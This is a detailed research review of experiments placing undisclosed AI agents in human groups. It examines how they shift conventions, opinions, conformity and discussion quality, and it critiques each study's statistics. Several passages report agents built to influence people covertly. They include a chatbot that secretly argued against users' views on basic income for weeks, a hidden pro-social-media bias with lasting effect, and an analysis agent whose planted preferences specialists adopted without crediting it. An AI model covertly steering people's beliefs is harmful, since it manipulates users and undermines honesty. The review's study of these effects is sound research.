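Groups also develop ideas by questioning them, giving reasons and combining them. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, studied this with 212 people in 92 groups that did the survival ranking. 28 groups had three people, 32 had two people and a supportive AI member, and 32 had two people and a contrarian AI member. Participants were again not told that any member was an AI. The set-up and numbers closely match those in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, so the two papers probably share data.

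Two coders classified all 3,160 messages. They noted, for example, whether a claim came with a reason, and whether the message introduced a new idea, asked for input, agreed, built on somebody's point or challenged it. Yan and colleagues then looked at which kinds of message occurred within a few turns of each other.

In groups with a supportive AI member, requests for input occurred together with messages that built on somebody's point more often than in all-human groups. In groups with a contrarian AI member, new ideas were more closely linked with challenges, and claims without reasons were more closely linked with claims that gave reasons. Both kinds of AI member strengthened the link between facts about the crash and correct reasoning about survival.

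It is unclear how much the people changed the way they argued, because the analysis included the AI members' messages, which made up roughly a third of the conversation. An agent told to disagree will produce more disagreement even if nobody else changes. Separating the two effects would require analyzing the human messages alone. The people did write about as many messages in mixed groups as in all-human ones.

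People who had talked with a contrarian agent also did better in their second individual ranking. They were about 10 points closer to the experts' ranking than people from all-human groups, after adjustment for their first attempt and how they took part in the discussion. The average error before the discussion was 46 points. People who had talked with a supportive AI member were about 4 points closer than those from all-human groups, but this difference could be due to chance. People whose messages contained a larger share of correct reasoning also did better, while writing more made no reliable difference.

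Yan and colleagues suggest that mild conflict made people think harder. But the agents ran on GPT-5, and the exercise has been in use since at least 1987, so the agents may have drawn on good answers in the model's training data. For example, a contrarian agent that says the lighter has no fuel is both disagreeing and supplying a useful fact. An experiment to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of information would need agents that disagree but have no more information about survival than the people they are talking to.

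## How does the share of AI members change what a group agrees on?

A few AI members may help a group settle on a shared convention, while a larger minority may make this harder. When most members are AI agents, the group may agree strongly again, but on a description that came from the agents. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their tangram game, in which 24 members described the same abstract figure in each of 40 rounds. Fairly good evidence suggests that people followed the agents when agents were in the majority. It is much less certain that agreement rises, falls and rises again as the share of agents grows, because the study had only one group at each share.

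### How the experiment measured agreement

The human members came from Chinese universities, passed a short screening test and wrote in English. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. In each round, partners earned more the more similar their sentences were. Nobody earned anything for agreement across the whole group, so a common description could arise only as members adjusted to one partner after another.

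Participants knew that any partner might be an AI, but they didn't know whether their group contained AI agents or how many.

To measure consensus strength, Chen and colleagues turn every description into an embedding and compare the members' embeddings in pairs. If s_ij(t) is the similarity between the descriptions by members i and j in round t, then member i's similarity to the rest of the group is

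y_i(t) = average of s_ij(t) over the 23 other members j

Some members have an unusual writing style and score low in every round. To adjust for this, Chen and colleagues subtract each member's own average over the 40 rounds, ȳ_i, and add the average for all members and rounds, ȳ. Consensus strength is the average of the adjusted scores:

C(t) = average of [y_i(t) − ȳ_i + ȳ] over all 24 members i

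The adjustment does not change the group's score. The average of the 24 personal averages is ȳ, so the two terms cancel and C(t) is the average similarity of all pairs in that round. But the adjustment makes the members' scores less spread out, so a statistical test that uses the adjusted scores will tend to make differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### Agreement between whom?

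A group of 24 has 276 pairs of members. The table gives the consensus strength in the last round and the number of pairs of each kind.

| Share of AI members | Humans | Agents | Consensus strength | Human–human pairs | Human–agent pairs | Agent–agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | 210 | 63 | 3 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 120 | 128 | 28 |
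| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 66 | 144 | 66 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 15 | 108 | 153 |

Compared with the all-human group, consensus was 8.0% stronger with 3 agents, 23.1% weaker with 8, 14.5% weaker with 12 and slightly stronger with 18. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number disrupt agreement, and a large number restore it.

The recovery at 75% is weak evidence of agreement among people, because only 15 of the group's 276 pairs consist of two people, while more than half consist of two agents. Chen and colleagues do not report similarity separately for agent pairs, human pairs and mixed pairs. If the agents' descriptions had an average similarity of 0.90 to one another, the 123 pairs that include at least one person would average only about 0.51.

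The mix of pairs could even make the average similarity dip and recover without any member adapting to another. Suppose that two people always have a similarity of 0.695, two agents 0.95, and a person and an agent 0.5. The group average would then fall to 0.63 when agents make up 33.3% of the group, where nearly half of the pairs are mixed, and rise to 0.76 at 75%. This invented example cannot explain the increase at 12.5%, where it gives a fall to 0.65. But it shows that the average alone is not evidence that a group has come together, which requires evidence about what the people in it did.

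### Who moved toward whom

Chen and colleagues therefore measured how far the agents had moved by the last round toward the people's average first description, and how far the people had moved toward the agents'. With three agents in the group, the agents moved by 0.822 on average and the people by 0.575. This difference could be due to chance because it is based on only three agents.

At the higher shares of AI members, people moved further than agents, and the differences were statistically significant. When agents made up 33.3% of the group, the person had moved further in about 81% of the possible pairs of one person and one agent, based on the reported test statistics. This rose to 90% when agents were half the group and 95% when they were three quarters.

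In the 12.5% group, the people also ended much closer to the agents' first descriptions than they had begun. Their average movement was 0.575, where 1 would roughly correspond to going from an unrelated description to an identical one. Chen and colleagues call this group's consensus human-led, which is a little too simple given how far the people moved.

### From rabbits to triangles

The content of the descriptions changed more clearly than the strength of agreement. The words that lasted in the 12.5% group included "rabbit" and "sit", while the 75% group wrote about triangles, squares and asymmetry. A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how far each description from the last five rounds compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.802 in the 12.5% group and 0.050 in the 75% group. Descriptions in the 75% group also treated the figure less often as a whole (0.353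 compared with 0.685) and never as doing something (0 compared with 0.385). Ratings by two other companies' models differed in the same direction.

Agents wrote three quarters of the descriptions in the 75% group, so its average would likely have differed even if the people had kept using analogies. But the people evidently changed too. Each group's 24 members wrote 120 descriptions over five rounds. If the test covered all of them, it compared 14,400 pairs of descriptions, one from each group, and the reported test statistic implies that the 12.5% group's description was more analogical in 14,389 of them. The six people in the 75% group wrote 30 of its descriptions, so they must have almost entirely given up analogies. This is better evidence of an agent-led consensus than the 0.725.

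Chen and colleagues argue that such a consensus is harder to relate to shared experience and harder for new members to adopt. They did not test this, since nobody joined a group partway through. Their game also did not reward informative descriptions. All the members saw the same figure every time, so they never had to distinguish it from others, and "a black shape" would have worked as a convention if everyone had written it.

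They also traced where the lasting words and ideas came from. For each word that appeared in all of the last five rounds, they counted how often agents and people used it in the three rounds after it first appeared. They did the same for ideas, using clusters of descriptions with similar meanings. They report that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up 33.3% of the group, and they compare the two figures. This comparison exaggerates the agents' influence because the 60.7% is already adjusted for the number of agents. If agents and people were equally likely to spread a lasting word, the result would be 50% at every share. A result of 60.7% means that the average agent used these words early on about one and a half times as often as the average person.

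Agents influenced a group's wording at a lower share of members than they needed to influence its ideas. When agents made up 33.3% of the group, their contribution to the lasting ideas was only about 36% on the same adjusted scale, which is less than an equal contribution per head. When they made up 75%, it was 100%.

### Why people might end up writing like the agents

Chen and colleagues start their explanation with the descriptions members give before the first exchange. Copies of one model describe the figure in similar ways, just as copies of GPT-4o suggest similar products. A person who meets several agents in a row therefore keeps seeing much the same description, while each human they meet writes a different one.

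This head start may have been large. To find figures that were neither obvious nor unrecognisable, Chen and colleagues had the same Qwen model describe each candidate ten times, and kept those whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. If the agents' first descriptions in the game were about as similar, the agents started at roughly the level of similarity that the all-human group reached after 40 rounds.

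The agents then changed less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people's descriptions moved toward their partners' more than the agents' did. Over the course of the game, people also shifted more from trying out other members' descriptions to repeating their own. When there are enough agents, the group's average description is close to theirs from early on, so people who move toward the average move toward the agents.

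Three more groups, each with 16 people and eight agents, tested parts of this account. The ratio in the table is the agents' contribution to lasting ideas divided by their contribution to lasting words.

| Agents in the group | Consensus strength | Ratio of ideas to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Agents told to imitate their partners | no significant change | 0.342 |
| Agents told to keep to their own wording | 0.483 | 1.304 |
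| Agents running on a smaller Qwen model | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Stubborn agents weakened consensus and had more influence on ideas relative to words, as expected if stability gives agents influence. Imitative agents had less of this influence. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which left the people to agree among themselves. However, the ratio of ideas to words is an awkward measure of influence because it also rises when agents contribute fewer words.

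Individual agents do not seem to have been especially influential. Chen and colleagues mapped whose descriptions moved toward whose, and found no significant difference between the influence scores of agents and people at any share of agents. The agents seem to have had influence because many of them wrote much the same thing.

Chen and colleagues describe the people's response as conformity to the group norm. A simpler explanation is that people wanted to be paid. In the 75% group, 18 of a person's 23 possible partners were agents, so describing triangles was the best way to match the next partner, whatever the person thought of doing so.

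This explanation fits an experiment in which members did better by choosing differently from others. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 choose between two roads, each of which slowed as more members took it. After every round, members got a message naming the road that had been less crowded and warning that others might switch to it. Agents running on a GPT model almost always avoided the named road and so crowded onto the other one. People in all-human groups took the named road 51% of the time. In groups with 5, 10 and 15 agents, people took it 65%, 83% and 91% of the time.

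People thus moved away from the agents when that saved them time and toward them when that earned them money. They did so without knowing accurately how many agents there were. When the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%, their average estimates were 63%, 67% and 69%.

Ezaki and colleagues also show why results for people and agents should be reported separately. With 15 agents, the average journey took 71 minutes overall, but 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents. The researchers ran eight groups at each share of agents, and groups with the same share gave similar results.

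### What people thought of the result

After the tangram game, participants rated how much they agreed with the group's final description. The six people in the group that was 75% AI agreed with it significantly less than the 21 people in the group that was 12.5% AI. They were also more inclined to say that AI had led the group to it, although this difference narrowly missed significance. People can evidently adopt a convention they do not much like, especially when they are paid to match their partners.

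Each participant then saw nine of their own exchanges again. For each, they judged whether the partner was a human or an AI and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description, from 1 to 5. Across all the mixed groups, people were 0.46 points less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. This estimate controls for the length of the partner's description, its similarity to the participant's own and its closeness to the group average. People were more willing to adopt descriptions that were close to their own or to the group average.

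In the 75% group the pattern reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as people becoming less resistant to AI. But in that group, descriptions that seemed to come from an AI probably also matched the convention, while adopting one that seemed human would have cost people money. The reversal is also based on at most 54 ratings by six people.

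People may not have objected to AI as such. They made both judgments from the same sentence, so a stiff list of triangles could have seemed machine-written and also been unappealing whoever wrote it. In a similar game, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of participants paired with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those paired with a human. Participants could tell the two apart far better than in the group chats where agents were told to write casually, which suggests that the agents' usual way of describing figures makes them recognizable. To separate dislike of the source from dislike of the style, an experimenter would have to show people the same description with different labels.

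Chen and colleagues also suggest that hiding which members are agents removes a protection against the agents' influence. The ratings offer limited support for this, because people gave them after the game and reported only what they would be willing to do.

### One group at each share

The experiment had 127 human participants, exactly enough for one group in each of its eight conditions. The p-value of 0.001 for the stronger consensus at 12.5% can therefore reflect only variation within the groups, whose members influenced one another, and not how much two all-human groups would differ by chance. If a second all-human group had scored 0.75, the results would not suggest that a few agents help.

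Groups set up identically can end with very different levels of disagreement. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) studied how statements about red meat and health spread through networks of 25 members. The researchers ran the all-AI network 21 times with the same instructions. Their reported effect size implies that final disagreement had a standard deviation of about 0.29 across those runs. They ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and final disagreement in the two differed by only 0.25.

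The fall in consensus at 33.3% is the best-supported part of Chen and colleagues' pattern. Three groups had that share of AI members and used the larger Qwen model, and all three reached a weak consensus, although two of them had agents with special instructions. The increase at 12.5% and the recovery at 75% each come from a single group. The 75% group had only six people, so one or two unusually compliant participants could have affected the result.

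Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of AI members at which a group moves from one regime to another may depend on the model, but they expect the main findings to hold for other models because most are trained similarly. Their own comparison gives reason to doubt this. With the smaller Qwen model, eight agents did not weaken consensus at all, and the result was 0.725, the same as with 18 agents running on the larger model. The experiment also used a single figure, and most participants were presumably writing in a second language. People who are less sure of their English may be more willing to copy a fluent partner.

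### Conventions among agents alone

Populations of AI agents can form conventions without any people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter after about 15 rounds.

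Chance partly determined which letter won, but some letters won far more often than others. This happened even when the model showed no initial preference. A Llama model choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on its first turn. Once it had a history, though, it treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences add up over many interactions, so testing a single agent may not reveal which convention a population will favour.

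Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. They cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%. Chen and colleagues' agents were not committed in this way, and their groups had no established convention to overturn. Still, such a wide range makes it unlikely that groups in general change at any one share of AI members.

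*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of model can also determine which convention a population adopts. When the options were "her" and "his", populations based on Qwen and on Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The individual models had nearly identical preferences beforehand. Early luck often decided the outcome in small populations, but outcomes became predictable in larger ones. The population size at which they became predictable ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A group of 24 may therefore be small enough for luck to matter, which is another reason to run each condition more than once.

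### Other games that mix people and agents

Other experiments confirm that people and agents can have trouble forming a convention together. In Jones and colleagues' game, one partner described a tangram and the other had to find it among ten. The partners alternated roles over 50 turns. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' game, a description had to distinguish one figure from the others. The table compares the first and last ten turns.

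| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 words, falling to 6 |
| Two agents | 56% | 99% | 58 words, falling to 56 |
| One person and one agent | 54% | about 70% | about 30 words at the end |

People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while pairs of agents described shapes or combined shapes with analogies. These agents ran on GPT-5, so the preference for geometry is not limited to Qwen.

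In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. The descriptions in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, but accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures similarly, not just describe them in a similar style. If so, giving agents in a larger group the same instructions might not prevent the disruption that Chen and colleagues found at intermediate shares of AI members.

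Conversation did not help either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), partners chatted freely while one described 12 baskets for the other to put in order. Over four rounds, the accuracy of human pairs rose by about four percentage points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round.

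In both studies, a mixed pair is half human and half AI, but it differs from a large group because the person must agree with their only partner or fail. In a group of 24, people can agree among themselves and accept that they will do badly whenever they meet an agent.

Agents do not always pull people toward their own conventions. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), people and a Llama model used invented words such as "watopo" to refer to coloured shapes. The 15 mixed pairs ended up with vocabularies more like those of human pairs than those of agent pairs, with shorter words and fewer words that stood for several things. The model may have been more flexible because it had no ready-made way to name shapes in an invented language, whereas a model can easily describe a tangram in English.

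A group with equal numbers of people and agents can also reach close agreement. In the study by Gaubert and colleagues, members saw statements from neighbouring positions in the network, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and revised it. After eight rounds, members of the mixed network disagreed least about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The variance of their views was 0.20, compared with 0.45 in the human network and an average of 0.36 in the all-AI networks.

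This may not contradict the weak consensus that Chen and colleagues found at 50%, because the two experiments measured different things. Gaubert and colleagues counted only whether a statement was for, against or neutral, so two members could agree completely in very different words. They also asked everyone to look for a statement that the group would accept, while Chen and colleagues' participants had to please only one partner at a time. Each result for half-AI groups also comes from a single group, so either could have turned out differently in a second run.

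## Do AI members change people's opinions in a discussion?

AI agents can change people's opinions on a topic when the agents discuss that topic and give reasons. Several agents that agree put more social pressure on people than a single agent does, but it is less certain that they change more minds. Some of the apparent change in opinion may be only a change in what people say.

Suppose Ana opposes a new cycle lane, but speaks in favour of it after three other members of her committee do. She may have learned something about accidents that convinced her, which is persuasion by argument. Or she may have heard nothing new and conformed to the majority, either because she thought three people were unlikely to be wrong or because she didn't want to be the odd one out. Psychologists call the first reason for conforming "informational influence" and the second "normative influence". Ana may also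 still oppose the lane and have agreed only to end the meeting. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, call this kind of agreement "compliance" and a real change of belief "conversion".

Two comparisons help tell these apart. If everybody hears the same arguments and only the number of members voicing them varies, any difference in opinions must come from that number. If Ana also answers privately, a difference between her private and public answers suggests that she agreed only in public. Asking her again some weeks later shows whether a real change lasted.

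### The diet debates

Early agents were bad at changing people's minds. Flamino and colleagues ran 37 debates about the best diet, with 97 active student participants. Ten debates had six people, ten had six agents, and 17 had three of each. The agents ran on GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 2 wrote about half of their replies because conversations between agents that all used GPT-4 quickly deteriorated.

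Each player chose a vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous diet and then invited other players to private chats. After each chat, both players could change their choice. A player earned one point for changing somebody's mind and three for holding the most popular opinion at the end. The top two players received double pay. The students learned only after the game whether any players had been agents.

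| Who could switch | Partner in the chat | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Person in an all-human game | Person | 32 of 250 (13%) |
| Person in a mixed game | Person | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| Person in a mixed game | Agent | 4 of 134 (3%) |
| Agent in a mixed game | Person | 43 of 134 (32%) |
| Agent in a mixed game | Agent | 38 of 148 (26%) |
| Agent in an all-agent game | Agent | 114 of 572 (20%) |

Flamino and colleagues' table shows that agents switched opinions 23% of the time and people 10%. The paper reports that agents switched 6.1 times more often, but that figure compares odds, the number of switches for every time a player did not switch. It also averages two very different comparisons. An agent's odds of switching were about three times a person's after a chat with a person, and about twelve times a person's after a chat with an agent, mainly because people so rarely switched after talking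 to an agent.

The agents were willing to switch opinions partly because their instructions told them how many players shared each opinion and that they could join a majority instead of winning the argument. An agent that changed its diet to match the majority was therefore following its instructions. The agents did earn more points than people.

People in mixed games changed their opinion after 6% of their chats, about half the rate in all-human games. The agents do not seem to have made people more stubborn in general, since people still switched after 16% of their chats with each other. But the mixed games included only 30 chats between two people, compared with 152 between a person and an agent.

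The agents probably failed to convince people partly because they were clumsy. They broke off chats when they reached their message limit, greeted people in the middle of a conversation, and sometimes argued against themselves. Fourteen students accused a player of being an AI. In the exit survey, students named an agent as the least convincing player 31 times and a person 11 times.

The agents did help people stay on topic. People in mixed games used more words related to diets, the climate or the game itself than people in all-human games. Flamino and colleagues count this as productivity, but it does not show that people argued better or made a better choice, because someone whose partner keeps mentioning vegan food is likely to mention it too.

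### What newer models have changed

Talking to an AI agent can change people's minds, and the earlier finding that it hardly ever does is out of date. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. Arguments full of facts and evidence changed views the most but also tended to be less accurate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

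These results are not directly comparable with those of the diet debates. The chatbots talked with one person at a time and did not pass as fellow students, and nobody earned money for ending up in the majority. A newer agent might still be less convincing in a game where players know that everyone has something to gain.

It is less clear whether newer agents are harder to sway. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes agents that still adopt the majority view, and the strongest models stay coordinated in groups of over a thousand. One insistent person sways some models less than others. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a test in which users kept repeating a false statement. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. The test concerned facts,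 though, and a model that holds firm on how many sides a square has may still give way on diets.

### One agent, three or five

Song, Tan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same (*Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, 2024). They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, and GPT-4 added only short reactions to what the participant said. A single agent presented all the arguments, while groups of three or five took turns presenting them. In every condition, the agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to AI agents. They rated their opinions from 1 to 6 in a questionnaire before and after the discussions.

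On average, people who talked with three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who talked with one such agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The gap is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but the evidence for it is weak. Each condition had only about 30 people. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, and it comes from one of eight such tests that Song and colleagues ran on people's opinions. They also found a difference for only one of the two topics.

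Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) attributes this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. People may resist five agents who all disagree with them, but Song and colleagues report no significant difference between three disagreeing agents and five, so there may be no effect for reactance to explain.

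The results for agents who agreed with the participant are equally hard to fit to a simple rule. People's opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five agents and three was significant. If more supporters made people more certain, three agents should have had a larger effect than one.

The evidence on social pressure is more consistent. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, people who talked with five agents scored higher than people who talked with one, by 0.7 points on the first topic and 0.8 on the second. In open-ended answers, one person (3%) reported pressure to agree when there was one agent, four (12%) when there were three, and six (20%) when there were five.

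The number of agents may not be the only reason for the difference in pressure. A separate agent hosted the discussion, and two participants recalled it pointing out that the other agents all agreed. It could not have done this with a single agent, so some of the pressure may have come from the announcement. Participants in the five-agent condition also happened to be younger, with an average age of 32, compared with 38 or 39 in the other two conditions. Younger people in the five-agent condition reported more pressure, so age could account for part of the difference.

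### What people write in a political chat

Simulated majorities also affect what people say about politics. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University asked about 360 Americans to imagine that they had just started a new job and three coworkers had invited them to an informal group chat. Participants knew the coworkers were AI agents. All three agents consistently took liberal positions in some chats and conservative positions in others. One coworker would raise a topic, give an opinion and ask for the participant's. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory vaccination of children and teaching about gender in primary schools.

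GPT-5.2 then rated the position each participant had expressed, from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), the average was +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones. In a second experiment, participants first rated their own ideology. Adjusted for these ratings, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38 respectively. The kind of chat explained 4% of the differences in participants' expressed positions, and their ideology explained 22%.

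With two groups of equal size, an effect that explains 4% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is similar to the effect of the openly persuasive chatbot on people's opinions about policy. The two results have different meanings, however, because the chatbot study measured people's questionnaire answers, and this one measured what they wrote to coworkers who had just stated their own views. Dolan (2026) notes in *People shift their political opinions to match the room* that what people say in such conversations does not always match what they privately believe.

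Participants had no real colleagues to offend, but they may have adjusted because they were acting out what a sensible new employee would write. In that case, the experiment is informative about offices but not very informative about the influence of AI. They may also have found some of the agents' arguments convincing. Asking participants privately about each topic after the chat would help to distinguish these explanations. The gap may also come from the rating method. GPT-5.2 judged each participant's position from the exchanges, and a polite "fair point" looks more conservative in a conservative chat than in a liberal one.

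### Spoken and written answers

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) presented 165 people in Russia with 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several, and collected both public and private answers. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers from one of three sources. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right.

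In the human condition, participants heard the choices of six confederates on a video call, an arrangement modelled on Asch's experiments. In the two AI conditions, they heard a robotic voice presented as an autonomous AI system, though a confederate was actually playing recordings. The voice stated only its choice in one condition and added a sentence or two of moral reasoning in the other. Participants gave their own answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form.

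With the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 0.8% with the AI that gave no reasons and 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People evidently told the group things they did not stand by in writing, and felt little need to do this with an AI. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI with reasons really changed people's moral judgments, about as much as the human majority changed their answers. The small gap between spoken and written answers isn't enough to show this, because someone who ignores the AI completely will also give the same answer twice. Venerina and colleagues say that people did ignore the AI when it gave no reasons. The written answers would show a private change only if they were closer to the AI's answers than those of people who never heard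 it.

The researchers' index of conformity is meant to provide this evidence, but they describe it in a contradictory way. It measures how far answers lie from "predicted" responses, which they say came from the control group, and they interpret a small distance as strong conformity. Yet they chose the AI's and the confederates' answers to oppose those of the control group. If their description is correct, a small distance means that people resisted. The average distances were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none, so people would have conformed most to the AI that gave none. The finding that the AI that gave reasons was as influential as six people is therefore much less certain than the finding about spoken and written answers.

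The comparison would be hard to interpret even with a clear index. The human majority had six members who gave no reasons, while there was only one AI and it gave reasons. A difference or similarity between the two could come from the number of voices, the reasons or the fact that one was a machine.

### Do copies of one model count as several voices?

Agreement between several people is evidence because they might have made different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy adds little. Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If n equally reliable members each estimate a number, and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

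n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. Five people whose errors are unrelated are worth five opinions. Five agents with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Song and colleagues' agents had even less claim to be five voices, since they were reading from one set of arguments.

Their participants may have understood this. The number of agents had no significant effect on how participants rated informational influence, such as whether the agents' opinion had affected their decision. When the agents disagreed with them, 32% of people found one agent's arguments convincing, compared with 27% for three agents and 36% for five. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as parts of one system and treat agreement among them as repetition, so more agents would add pressure but not credibility.

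That is plausible, but Song and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought the agents had reached their views independently. The study could also have missed a moderate increase in informational influence because its sample was small.

People who do not know that the agents are machines have less reason to discount the agents' agreement with one another. Participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats could barely tell AI members from humans. If three copies of a model argue for the same option, a person may well count them as three strangers who have each thought about it. Undisclosed agents could then have the informational influence that Song and colleagues did not find, even though the three copies add hardly more than one opinion to the group. An experimenter could test this by telling some people that the three agents are machines, presenting the same agents to others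 as ordinary members, and asking everyone privately how independent the agents seemed.

### Persuasion that waits for an opening

An agent that hides its purpose may have little influence if its topic rarely comes up. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, some used a version for eight weeks that secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers told it to mention the subject in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

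| Kind of persuasion | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect of stealth mainly to a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the participants in the stealth condition. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%.

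Lack of opportunity cannot be the whole explanation. If stealth persuasion affected only the 60% who encountered the subject, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, far below the open conversation's 0.36. But the chatbot mentioned basic income to these people only briefly, in a few conversations, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

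A second test in the same study is closer to a group discussion. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable view of it with some participants and a balanced view with the others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained after three weeks. A chatbot's hidden bias can therefore have a lasting effect when people discuss the topic with it.

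In most of the group experiments, the researchers set the topic, as an agenda does for a committee, so an AI member does not have to wait for it to come up. The figure of 0.034 is more relevant to an AI member of a family or office chat where politics seldom comes up. Even there the comparison is only approximate, because the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and had no majority to fit in with.

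An agent's hidden preferences can influence people much more when it is helping them with a task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The specialists may have had no strong view on these choices of method, and people are probably harder to sway on issues such as abortion or guns.

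People who notice that an AI is biased may still be influenced by it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people talked with a politically biased model. About half of them recognised the bias, and the model influenced them as much as it did the others. Each person was alone with the model, however. In a group, someone who notices that a member is arguing for one side can say so, and the others can bring up what that member left out.

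## Does an undisclosed AI member's manner affect discussion quality and performance?

Independent raters judge a group's discussion to be better when it has a supportive AI member, but that member does not reliably improve what the people in the group can do afterwards. A contrarian AI member can make people feel less safe to speak up, and how much it harms the discussion seems to depend on the task. The main evidence is Yan and colleagues' experiment with 905 people in 572 groups of three, in which the two kinds of agent differed only in manner.

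Each group had one of six compositions. Groups had three people, two people and one agent (supportive or contrarian), or one person and two agents (both supportive, both contrarian or one of each). Every group did one of three tasks: the movie plot, the self-driving car dilemma or the survival ranking. There were 18 combinations of composition and task, with about 32 groups in each.

### What the agents were told to do

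Yan and colleagues instructed the contrarian agent to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus, be blunt, and occasionally seem annoyed or indifferent by writing "whatever" or "idc" (I don't care). The supportive agent praised ideas, thanked people, asked for their opinions and disagreed only gently. They describe both personas as constructive, but writing "idc" to a teammate is hard to call constructive. Their contrarian results show the effect of a mildly rude teammate, and a polite sceptic might have a different effect.

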